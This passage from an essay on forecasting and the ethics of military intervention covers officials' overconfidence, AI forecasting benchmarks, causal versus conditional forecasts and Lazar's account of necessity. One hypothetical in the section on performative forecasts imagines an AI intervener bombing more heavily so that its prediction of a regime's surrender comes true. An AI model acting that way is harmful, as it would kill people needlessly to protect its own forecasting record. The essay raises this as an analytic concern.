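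Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 2,500 of the 63,130 answers were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. A fully informed person could have answered the factual questions with 0 or 100 percent, but most officials didn't know the answers and had to say how sure they were. American officials did the same in 2011 when they judged whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan.

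### How overconfident they were

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. (Friedman's introduction gives 58, and *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, a summary from his university, Dartmouth, rounds the figure to about 60.) When they expressed certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

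Friedman compares the officials with members of the public who volunteered for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. He also compares them with 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts.

| Stated chance | True, officials | True, Good Judgment Project | True, Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
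| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials did much worse than the volunteers and about as badly as the paid respondents. The comparison with the volunteers is looser because they answered different questions. Judgements that officials made with 95 percent confidence were correct little more often than those they made with 80 percent confidence.

The statements the officials thought more likely were more often true, but overconfidence cancelled out most of the benefit of what they knew. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" every time. Sixteen percent could have expected a better score from picking numbers at random. Ninety-six percent would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain, and the most certain officials tended to have the worst scores.

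The pattern appeared in all nineteen cohorts, among soldiers and civilians, men and women, Americans and others. Unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain it, because some officials answered in the standard phrases of American intelligence reports instead, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The officials were even more overconfident on forecasts, though Friedman warns that the forecasting questions may have been harder.

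### False positives

Statements that officials gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points. The officials seemed more likely to believe false statements than to reject true ones, but a survey that happened to include many plausible false statements would produce the same pattern.

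To rule this out, Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one at random. Half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and the sum was above 100 for 244 of them.

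Friedman offers two explanations. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and overrate what they can easily imagine. Or they may tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. On either explanation, naming an outcome in the question raises the probability people give it, here by about five percentage points. This is enough to matter near a threshold. Suppose an adviser believes, on reflection, that an intervention has a 0.67 chance of success. She says 0.72 when asked whether it will succeed, but 0.38 when asked whether it will fail, which implies a 0.62 chance of success. If the intervention needs a 0.7 chance of success, her estimate meets the threshold only under the first wording.

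Governments considering an intervention tend to ask whether a threat exists and whether a plan will work. A false positive on either question makes the case for force look better than it is. In the earlier example, the intervener would overrate both the chance that the regime will kill 100,000 people and the chance of stopping it. The same tendency towards false positives can favour restraint if someone asks whether sanctions would work.

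Friedman suspects that this bias contributes to the exaggeration of threats and to wars that both sides expect to win. He cites the American analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. He recommends that analysts divide their probability among several possibilities (centrifuges, rockets, something else) instead of judging one alone. They then can't raise the probability of one explanation without lowering that of another. Before the Kosovo war, the same exercise would have made officials estimate the probability that mass expulsions would follow bombing.

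### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials chosen at random read an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, with a graph of the results, and learned that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

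The officials who read the explanation had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. This is a real improvement for so little effort, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But it closed only about two fifths of the gap to 0.250, the score for answering "50 percent" every time, so even the trained officials did worse than that on average. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

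Of the improvement, 91 percent came from officials giving less extreme answers. The average distance of an answer from 50 percent fell from 28 percentage points to 23. The training apparently taught officials to tone down their estimates, and did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Toning down estimates is useful only for people who are overconfident.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested seventy Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts did two tasks, both about the populations of large cities. In one, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were far too narrow at first, and the course made them better calibrated. In the other, they judged statements true or false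 and said how sure they were. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered analysts' confidence, without giving them a better sense of when they were right. Mandel and Tetlock had already worried, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, that agencies may just produce underconfidence if they keep warning analysts against overconfidence without first measuring it.

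### Correcting a forecast of 0.9

The intervention in the earlier example is proportionate only if its chance of success is above 0.7, so it passes if officials put the chance at 0.9. But if events that officials give a 0.9 chance happen only 60 percent of the time, the expected number of lives saved falls from 90,000 to 60,000. That is less than the weighted harm of 70,000, so the intervention is disproportionate.

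With these figures, the correction changes the verdict only for people who weigh harms at between six and nine. Someone who weighs them at five, and so needs only 0.5, would approve either way.

On Friedman's figures, officials would struggle to make any claim strong enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. Statements to which they assigned a 95 percent probability were true 62 percent of the time. Even when they were certain, answering either 0 or 100 percent, they were right less than three quarters of the time. Their tendency to false positives suggests that they were right less often when they answered 100 than when they answered 0.

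Friedman recommends that officials make much the same correction. When they think something is likely, they should treat the chance as closer to 60 percent than 90 percent, and they should adjust other people's advice in the same way.

Applying this correction to every judgement raises a mathematical problem. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that if someone's probabilities are consistent with one another, no general rule of the form "when they say X, read Y" can change them and keep them consistent. Suppose a crisis can end in exactly one of ten ways, and an adviser gives each a 10 percent chance. Statements that Friedman's officials put at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, but correcting all ten chances to 32 percent would make them add up to 320 percent instead of 100.

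The same problem arises in the example, because a 0.9 chance of success is also a 0.1 chance of failure. Correcting the 0.9 with Friedman's results gives a 0.57 chance of success. Correcting the 0.1 gives a 0.32 chance of failure, or a 0.68 chance of success. Both chances of success are below 0.7, so the intervention still falls short, though only narrowly in the second case.

Kadane and Fischhoff do allow corrections for particular kinds of event. If a forecaster is known to predict rain too often, one can lower the probabilities she gives for rain and raise those she gives for dry weather. Correcting officials' claims that interventions will succeed would be legitimate too, but it would require a record of such claims, which Friedman's survey doesn't provide. A correction learned from one set of questions can also make answers to another set worse, because people tend to be overconfident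 on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

### From the survey to a decision about war

Few of Friedman's questions asked whether a use of force would achieve its aim. The officials were also answering a survey rather than making decisions, and they put less effort into it than they would into their work. Friedman accepts that he measured their first intuitions. He thinks these still matter, because people adjust too little from their first impressions, and because leaders often decide under time pressure or without much analysis, as the Bush administration did over Iraq.

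Still, one study of forecasts that analysts made as part of their job found the opposite bias, underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from internal reports by the Canadian government's analysts for the Middle East and Africa. In 94 percent of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, and the Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes corrected for the underconfidence by making the forecasts more extreme, which raised 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0.75. In the example, an intervention that fails at 0.6 would pass after this correction.

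A stated probability of 0.9 may mean 0.6 or near certainty, depending on who produced it and how. Mandel and Barnes caution other intelligence organisations against making their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record, and the same caution applies to adopting Friedman's correction.

A manager reviewed each Canadian forecast, the analyst usually consulted other experts, and both knew they might have to defend it to sceptical readers. Friedman's survey had no such process, and he suggests that an organisation's procedures may curb its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. The analysts also had no policy of their own to protect, unlike the officials planning the war in Iraq. Some forecasts were too vague to score, but giving the ones with unclear outcomes middling marks raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

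Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that make people favour conflict, such as thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones. The experiments didn't measure overconfidence, however, and Friedman cites other studies in which groups with varied views made better forecasts, and some in which like-minded groups became more extreme.

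Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up 15 percent of the judgements in the Canadian reports. A forecast that force will stop a massacre is conditional, so the analysts' excellent record is not direct evidence that they could have predicted what an intervention would achieve.

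## AI forecasters in 2026: accuracy on events and on the effects of actions

AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. In mid-2025, a team of the ten best AI bots still lost clearly to professional forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people publish and score predictions. By the summer of 2026, the two were almost exactly level. But an intervener has to predict what its own use of force would change, and AI systems have been much weaker at that skill in the few places where researchers can test it.

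### ForecastBench

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so the systems' training data can't contain the answers. Software generates half of the questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and economic series. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already estimated each event's probability.

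The institute turns Brier scores into an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always answers "50 percent" gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score a little over 61.

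In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several language models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covers only the questions made from statistics.

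The human results in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones every round. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the 39 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams beat individuals. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026, which should resolve some of these problems.

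The officials in Friedman's survey were so overconfident that an AI system anywhere near superforecaster level would probably be more accurate than most officials' first guesses on questions like these.

### What the systems add to the market price

On market questions, the forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system could do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

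*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The forecasts of 442 entries were significantly worse than that price, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, and both beat the price on a test without that correction. The comparison is slightly harsh, because the forecasters saw an older, less accurate price. On this evidence, the best AI system adds roughly as much to the market price as the superforecasters do, and most systems would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price.

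The institute also runs a set of simple models twice on the same questions, once with the betting-market price and once without. They score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Answering "50 percent" every time would score 50, barely less than the models score without the price, and copying the price unchanged would score about 71. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the experiment understates what AI can do without a market price. The result still matters for an intervener, who would have no betting market to consult about a secret military plan.

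Human forecasters can also beat the market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.086 for its forecasters on the eve of 16 American elections, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. Sixteen races are too few to establish much, and no AI system took part. According to Good Judgment, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on American interest-rate decisions only matched the market, and the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data.

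### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus offers a cleaner test of independent forecasting, because its professionals answer in private and the bots never see their forecasts. Each side's answers are combined into a team forecast. For each question the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for six seasons.

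| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a probability of 0.70 to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 0.57, and a score of −0.26 means they typically gave it 0.698. The second gap is so small that chance alone would easily produce it (p = 0.935).

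The average bot is still well behind the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Good Judgment notes that the questions are short-term. Such questions fit the narrow measure of success in *The Responsibility to Protect*, whether the killing stops, better than Helal's broader one.

Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup, open to people and AI systems, with about fifty questions such as whether the United States will attack Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that people had taken the top two places in the latest cup and an AI system from the company Preseen had come third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that by 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial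 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system had won a cup for the first time. With about fifty questions, luck affects the rankings a good deal, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. The results are still consistent with those of the more careful contest.

### Forecasting armed conflict

ForecastBench generates some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest around the world. But the score for such questions combines them with others about share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, so a system could do well overall without being especially good at forecasting violence. The institute also thinks AI systems may have an advantage on questions of this type because they can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar things have happened. That helps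 most when a conflict carries on as before, whereas in Kosovo the important change was that Serb forces went from fighting guerrillas to driving civilians out of the province.

Real conflicts provide few examples of such turning points, so researchers also use simulated ones. One source is Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which rival civilizations found cities, trade, form alliances and conquer one another. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models written reports on eight games paused at turn 60. The researchers then continued each game from that point 1,000 times with different random events. These runs gave them a close estimate of the true probability of each outcome, which no real conflict can provide.

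On questions about quantities, such as how many cities a civilization would have, the models set the upper end of their ranges too low. The true figure should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but it did so 56 percent of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead. In forecasts of real measles cases from old American records, it did so 82 percent of the time at 20 weeks ahead. If forecasts of war deaths have this fault, which the study didn't test, they will make interventions look more proportionate than they are. American officials made a similar mistake when they estimated the cost of the Iraq war.

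The models erred the other way on rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 0.13 to 0.34 for events in the game whose true chance averaged 0.02. An intervener with this fault would greatly overestimate the risk of setting off a larger war and would hold back unnecessarily. It might also overestimate the risk of an unlikely massacre. Lee and colleagues ran the models on low reasoning settings and without tools, so the best forecasting systems might do better.

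Sudden shocks are a further problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used Freeciv to study how models forecast when war, conquest or regime change breaks a trend. According to its subtitle, more capable models forecast worse "when it matters most". *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper on the same project, describes one result in which about half of the treasuries at the longest horizons ended up below a level that the model gave them only a 10 percent chance of falling below. In the later study, more capable models generally scored better, but the link was weak for Freeciv events whose outcome was in real doubt.

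### Event, conditional and causal forecasts

The contests on ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly test event forecasts, which give the probability that something will happen. De Neufville points out that decision makers find it hard to know what to do with a single probability. They need to compare what would happen under each of their options.

Lee, Merrill and Karger write an event forecast as P(Y), a conditional forecast as P(Y | X), and a causal forecast as P(Y | do(X)). P(Y | X) is the chance of Y if X happens, while P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone intervenes to set X. Conditional and causal forecasts can differ on whether X raises or lowers the chance of Y.

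Suppose there are 100 severe crises and 100 mild ones. In a severe crisis, a mass killing follows 80 percent of the time if nobody intervenes and 60 percent of the time if somebody does. In a mild crisis, the figures are 20 and 15 percent. Intervention lowers the risk in both kinds of crisis, but states intervene in 80 of the severe ones and only 20 of the mild ones.

| Crises | Number | Mass killings | Rate |
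|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with intervention | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Severe, without | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Mild, with intervention | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Mild, without | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| All, with intervention | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| All, without | 100 | 32 | 32% |

Suppose a new crisis begins, and a forecaster who has this record doesn't know how severe the crisis is. Her event forecast should be 41.5 percent, because 83 of the 200 crises led to mass killings. Her conditional forecasts should be 51 percent if someone intervenes and 32 percent if nobody does. All three forecasts are correct and would score well. But a government that treated the difference between the last two as the effect of intervening would wrongly conclude that intervention makes a mass killing 19 percentage points more likely. There would have been 75 mass killings if states had intervened in all 200 crises and 100 if they had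 intervened in none, so the causal forecast is that intervention lowers the chance by 12.5 percentage points on average.

Suppose each mass killing takes 100,000 lives and each intervention kills 1,000 civilians. If each civilian killed again counts as much as seven deaths prevented, the weighted harm is 7,000. Intervention is then proportionate in a severe crisis, where it prevents 20,000 deaths on average, but not in a mild one, where it prevents 5,000. A government that relied on the conditional forecasts would reject intervention in both cases.

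The error can also favour intervention. If states intervened mostly where they expected an easy win, their record would make intervention look more effective than it is. *The Responsibility to Protect* encourages states to choose cases this way by calling for reasonable prospects of success.

### Whether more data or better models would help

In the example, a forecaster can avoid the mistake by treating severe and mild crises separately. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports a similar suggestion from people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that an AI system could make conditional forecasts for every combination of relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but easy for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

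It works only if the important factors are on record. States may intervene because of secret intelligence or a diplomat's sense that a regime is about to start killing, and neither appears in a public database.

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, studied the same problem in shops. A retailer may cut prices more deeply when it expects strong demand. Sales data then show low prices alongside high sales, partly because of the prices and partly because of the demand, which nobody recorded. In their simplest version, a model fitted to the data learns

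β − δ × Var(ξ) ÷ Var(log p)

as the effect of price on sales. Here β is the true effect, ξ is the unrecorded demand, p is the price, and δ is how strongly the retailer cuts prices when demand is high. If the retailer ignores demand, δ is zero and the model learns the truth. Otherwise it overstates how much a price rise would hurt sales. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more records of the same behaviour won't remove the error.

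In their tests, when unrecorded demand influenced prices, more data generally improved forecasts of sales but not predictions of what a price change would do. On real records of breakfast cereal sales, the most accurate forecasting model predicted lower sales after a 10 percent price rise in only 84 percent of cases. An econometric method that forecast sales less accurately got the direction right every time. It used an instrument, which is something that shifts prices, is unrelated to demand, and affects sales only through price. The equivalent for interventions might be whether an aircraft carrier happened to be nearby for unrelated reasons, but there have been too few interventions to learn much from such coincidences.

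Hong and colleagues tested models trained on tables and time series. A language model can also draw on written accounts of how wars work, but whether that is enough has to be tested directly. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. In November 2026 the people he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected it to improve gradually rather than suddenly, and were working on a better measure.

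### Replaying a game with one change

A game can be reloaded to see what would have happened otherwise, which is impossible with a real crisis. In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed scoring counterfactual forecasts on computer-played *Civilization* games. Lee, Merrill and Karger did so with Freeciv in June 2026. They copied a saved game, gave one civilization a republican government or 500 extra gold, and continued play. They describe these pilots as demonstrations.

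Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger experiment with 475 simulated worlds and eleven language models. They continued each saved game in several ways. One copy had no changes. Another had a single real change, such as more money, a new attitude towards a neighbour or more frequent disasters. A third had a placebo, a change that should make little or no difference. The models read the history of the game and forecast what would follow with and without the change. Li and colleagues then compared the predicted effect with the difference between the games as played. (Some of that difference is luck, because an edit can also alter the game's random numbers.)

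The sizes of the predicted effects were scored on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is no better than predicting no effect. With full information about the visible state of the game, all eleven models scored below zero. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. Depending on the model, between 17 and 35 percent of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the real effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes.

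Errors of this size could reverse a judgement of proportionality. In the mild crises above, intervention lowers the chance of a mass killing by 5 percentage points, which saves 5,000 people in expectation, less than the weighted harm of 7,000. A forecaster who got the direction of the effect right but doubled its size would expect intervention to save 10,000 people and would wrongly judge it proportionate.

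Models that were good at ordinary forecasting weren't always good at predicting the effects of actions. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best but was middling at judging the direction of an effect. Li and colleagues also had four models advise another AI that was playing the game. On average, the player did slightly worse with advice from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, than when it reviewed its own plan. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped. This is the most direct evidence so far that a system's good record of forecasting events is not enough to infer that it would give good advice on intervening, although it comes from one game.

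This weakness may be fixable. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to +0.13 when it was given tools and a manual describing the game's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds. So the effects were partly predictable, and the model had lacked knowledge of how its world worked. For real wars, the nearest thing to such a manual is history, but states chose which crises to enter, and nobody observed what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

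The Forecasting Research Institute's larger study, in November, asked conditional questions about the strategy game Freeciv. Lee, Merrill and colleagues told each model one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked it to forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but by the wrong amount. None beat simply using the average rate from other games.

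The same study tested causal forecasting with a simulated epidemic. Models predicted how many people would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better still. AI systems can evidently forecast an action's effects when the mechanism is simple and well understood. A war is more like the strategy game Freeciv, where several parties respond to one another. But Freeciv is easier to predict in one respect, because its civilizations follow fixed programs. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to human-like opponents who adapt.

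### Forecasts that change what they predict

A regime can also react to the forecast itself. For instance, NATO's public expectation of a short campaign may have given Milosevic a reason to wait it out.

Suppose a regime has a 0.8 chance of starting a massacre if nobody threatens it with force and a 0.2 chance if somebody does. Other governments trust a particular forecaster and make the threat whenever it publishes a probability of 0.5 or more. Any such forecast lowers the true chance to 0.2, while any lower forecast leaves it at 0.8, so no published probability can be correct. If the governments responded more gradually, so that the true chance was 0.8 minus 0.6 times the published probability, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

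Publishing 0.8 in the first case probably saves lives, but it also worsens the forecaster's record. If the massacre doesn't happen, as is now likely, the squared gap is 0.64, which is a very poor score even though the warning worked. Choosing forecasters by their Brier scores would therefore penalise those whose warnings prevent massacres.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts as a way out of what it calls the "prophet's dilemma". In the example, the forecaster would publish 0.8 without a threat and 0.2 with one, and both numbers remain correct whatever the governments decide. But once the governments have made their threat, nobody can check the first number, because nobody will observe what the regime would have done without it. The forecast also influences which number can be checked, since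 the governments act on it. A forecaster who wrongly published 0.95 for the first number would prompt the same threat, and that number would never be tested.

An intervener could keep its forecasts secret, but then outsiders couldn't check them against what happened unless it released them later. Even with secret forecasts, an intervener can still influence the outcomes it predicts. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. No source here discusses an AI that does this in a war, but any intervener could. If it predicts that a regime will surrender within a month and bombs more heavily as the deadline approaches, it may be right about the date because it killed more people than it needed to.

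## The defender who knows of a safer option: how better foresight tightens the limits

An intervener that could reliably predict the effects of its own actions would have an advantage that neither states nor current AI systems have. It would sometimes be permitted to use force when a less informed intervener would not, but knowing more can also remove permissions that a less informed intervener has. It may know of a less harmful way to stop the killing, or know that intervening will cause deaths that nobody else expects.

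### The hidden button

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar imagines an attacker who is about to kill a defender. The defender can shoot her dead or press a hidden button under his desk that would raise an impenetrable barrier between them. He doesn't know the button exists, and nobody could expect him to, so he shoots.

The killing was unnecessary on the facts but necessary on the defender's evidence, because shooting was the least harmful way to save himself that he could have known about. In a second case, a defender shoots his attacker in the leg to spare her life, but the bullet cuts an artery and she dies. Because of a freak of anatomy, a shot to the head would not have killed her. The leg shot was therefore necessary on the evidence but not on the facts. In a third case, a defender throws a grenade at an attacker who is standing beside a bystander, although a rifle shot would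 have stopped the attack. By luck, the attacker and the bystander both survive, so the grenade was necessary on the facts but not on the evidence.

Lazar thinks the evidence-relative standpoint matters most for self-defence and war. There is nearly always some way to stop an attacker without killing her, such as a bullet in exactly the right place and at the right angle. If the mere existence of such a shot made killing unnecessary, lethal defence would almost never be permissible, and he calls this "a very short route to pacifism". Defenders know in general that attackers can survive a well-placed shot, but they don't know how to place it in the case in front of them.

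If the defender does know about the button, he is not permitted to shoot, because he can save himself without harming anyone. This follows directly from Lazar's definition, although his own example is about a defender who doesn't know. Lazar also discusses a case in which people in the same danger have different evidence. Three people each face an attacker. Each can save himself by killing his attacker, but if all three cooperate they can subdue the attackers without killing anyone. If two of them have good reason to expect cooperation and the third does not, the third might be justified in killing while the other two are not.

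Lazar's worry about pacifism then applies again to an extremely well-informed intervener. The more it knows about how to stop each attacker without killing, the closer its evidence comes to the full facts, and on the full facts killing is almost never necessary. An intervener with perfect foresight and unlimited skill would be close to a pacifist in practice. Real interveners would be much further from pacifism because they also need the means to act on what they know. Knowing that a massacre would stop if a particular colonel were abroad next Tuesday does not help an intervener that cannot get him to leave.

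### A safer option that might fail

The choice is easy because the button always works. In war the safer option is usually less likely to succeed, and Lazar tries several definitions of necessity before he finds one that accounts for this. In his example, a defender can either shoot the attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance.

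On the simplest definition, harm is necessary only if the defender couldn't avert the threat with less. He would then have to try disarming his attacker even if that had only a 0.1 chance of working, as though his own life didn't matter. Requiring the less harmful option to have a "sufficiently high" chance of success leaves open how high. Lazar therefore tries letting proportionality set the level. The defender may seek the best chance of survival he can get without doing disproportionate harm, and must choose the least harmful option that gives him at least that chance. This allows him to shoot in the first case, but also when disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success, so he may kill her instead of breaking her rib to gain an extra 0.05. Requiring him to accept a "similar" chance creates the same problem at the point where chances stop being similar.

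Lazar concludes that no threshold will work and that the defender must compare the options directly. A more harmful option is necessary only if the extra protection justifies the extra harm. If one option inflicts 10 units of morally weighted harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm than the first but averts only four more.

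McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, independently reached much the same view. In one of his examples, ten culpable people are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving everyone, or kill one of them in a way that is certain to save everyone but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer must accept the lower chance of success. The extra 1 percent would save one more victim on average, which doesn't justify killing two bystanders.

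The same comparison can be very demanding for an intervener. In the earlier example, bombing has a 0.8 chance of saving 100,000 people and will kill 10,000 civilians, and each civilian killed counts as much as seven deaths prevented. Suppose that cutting the killers' fuel supplies and radio links could save the same 100,000 people but would kill 1,000 civilians, and that there is time for only one of the two plans. Bombing would kill 9,000 more civilians, which counts as much as 63,000 deaths prevented. It is therefore necessary only if it saves more than 63,000 additional people on average, so the safer plan's chance of success must be below 0.17.

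A state and a better forecaster could both know about the safer plan and still have different permissions. If the state's evidence puts the plan's chance at 0.1, bombing is necessary for the state. An intervener whose evidence puts it at 0.4 may not bomb, although half the time or more the safer plan would fail and the 100,000 would die. (An intervener could also find that a plan on which states had relied was hopeless, and then bombing might be necessary where states would have thought otherwise.)

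Better foresight also gives an intervener more options to compare. Lazar compares the options in pairs, counting doing nothing as one of them, so four options require six comparisons and a hundred require 4,950. A planning staff could hardly finish that many in time to stop a massacre, but a machine might. McMahan warns that pairwise comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking, since option A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. If so, even perfect forecasts wouldn't always identify a best option.

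An intervener also cannot simply choose the plan that is gentlest on the attackers. McMahan imagines a victim who can either kill her would-be murderer or incapacitate him in a way that still lets him break both her legs. She may accept the broken legs to spare his life. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her is not permitted to accept them on her behalf, though he leaves the question open. An intervener with a duty to protect the people it is trying to save is in the same position, and may have to explain why they should bear extra risk so that their attackers can live.

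One part of Lazar's account favours the better informed. He argues that necessity is harder to satisfy when it is doubtful that a threat is real, or that it is unjustified, because the doubt gives more weight to the harm done to the supposed attackers and less to the benefit of stopping them. Soldiers usually face far more such doubt than someone fighting off an assailant. If an intervener could establish that a regime was about to start killing, it could justify more force than a state that only suspected it.

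### Whether foresight changes the permission or only reveals it

On the fact-relative view, the defender was never permitted to shoot, because the barrier was available all along. Learning about the button only shows him that shooting was already wrong, though nobody should blame him for having done it. On the evidence-relative view, he was permitted to shoot as long as he couldn't have known about the button, and he loses that permission once he learns about it.

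On both views, someone who knows about the button should press it. The views differ on what the uninformed defender was permitted to do, so the dispute matters less to an intervener with superior foresight than to everyone who lacks it. If such an intervener stays out because it foresees a disaster, and a state that can't foresee it goes in, the state did nothing wrong on the evidence-relative view, but on the fact-relative view it did wrong with a good excuse.

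For a state, much then depends on what counts as available evidence. The defender in Lazar's example couldn't have known about the button. But suppose a forecaster with an excellent record has told a government that the safer plan has a 0.4 chance of success, or would tell it if asked. A reasonable government would at least ask. If the forecast counts as available, it tightens the limits on the government too, whether or not the government takes the advice. This is an inference, because Lazar doesn't settle what counts as available, or whether a group's evidence is that of its best-informed member, its average member or all its members together. If a coalition included an AI with better information than the generals, whether its bombing was justified could depend on whose evidence counted.

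An intervener can't escape the problem by adopting the fact-relative view, because it can know the facts only through its evidence. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan considers the objection that proportionality shouldn't depend on what it is reasonable to believe. He answers that, in practice, anyone trying to work out whether an act will be proportionate, or even whether it was, has to rely on what it is reasonable to believe. Better foresight narrows the gap between evidence and facts, but only an intervener that knew everything could close it.

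### Harms that only a better forecaster can see

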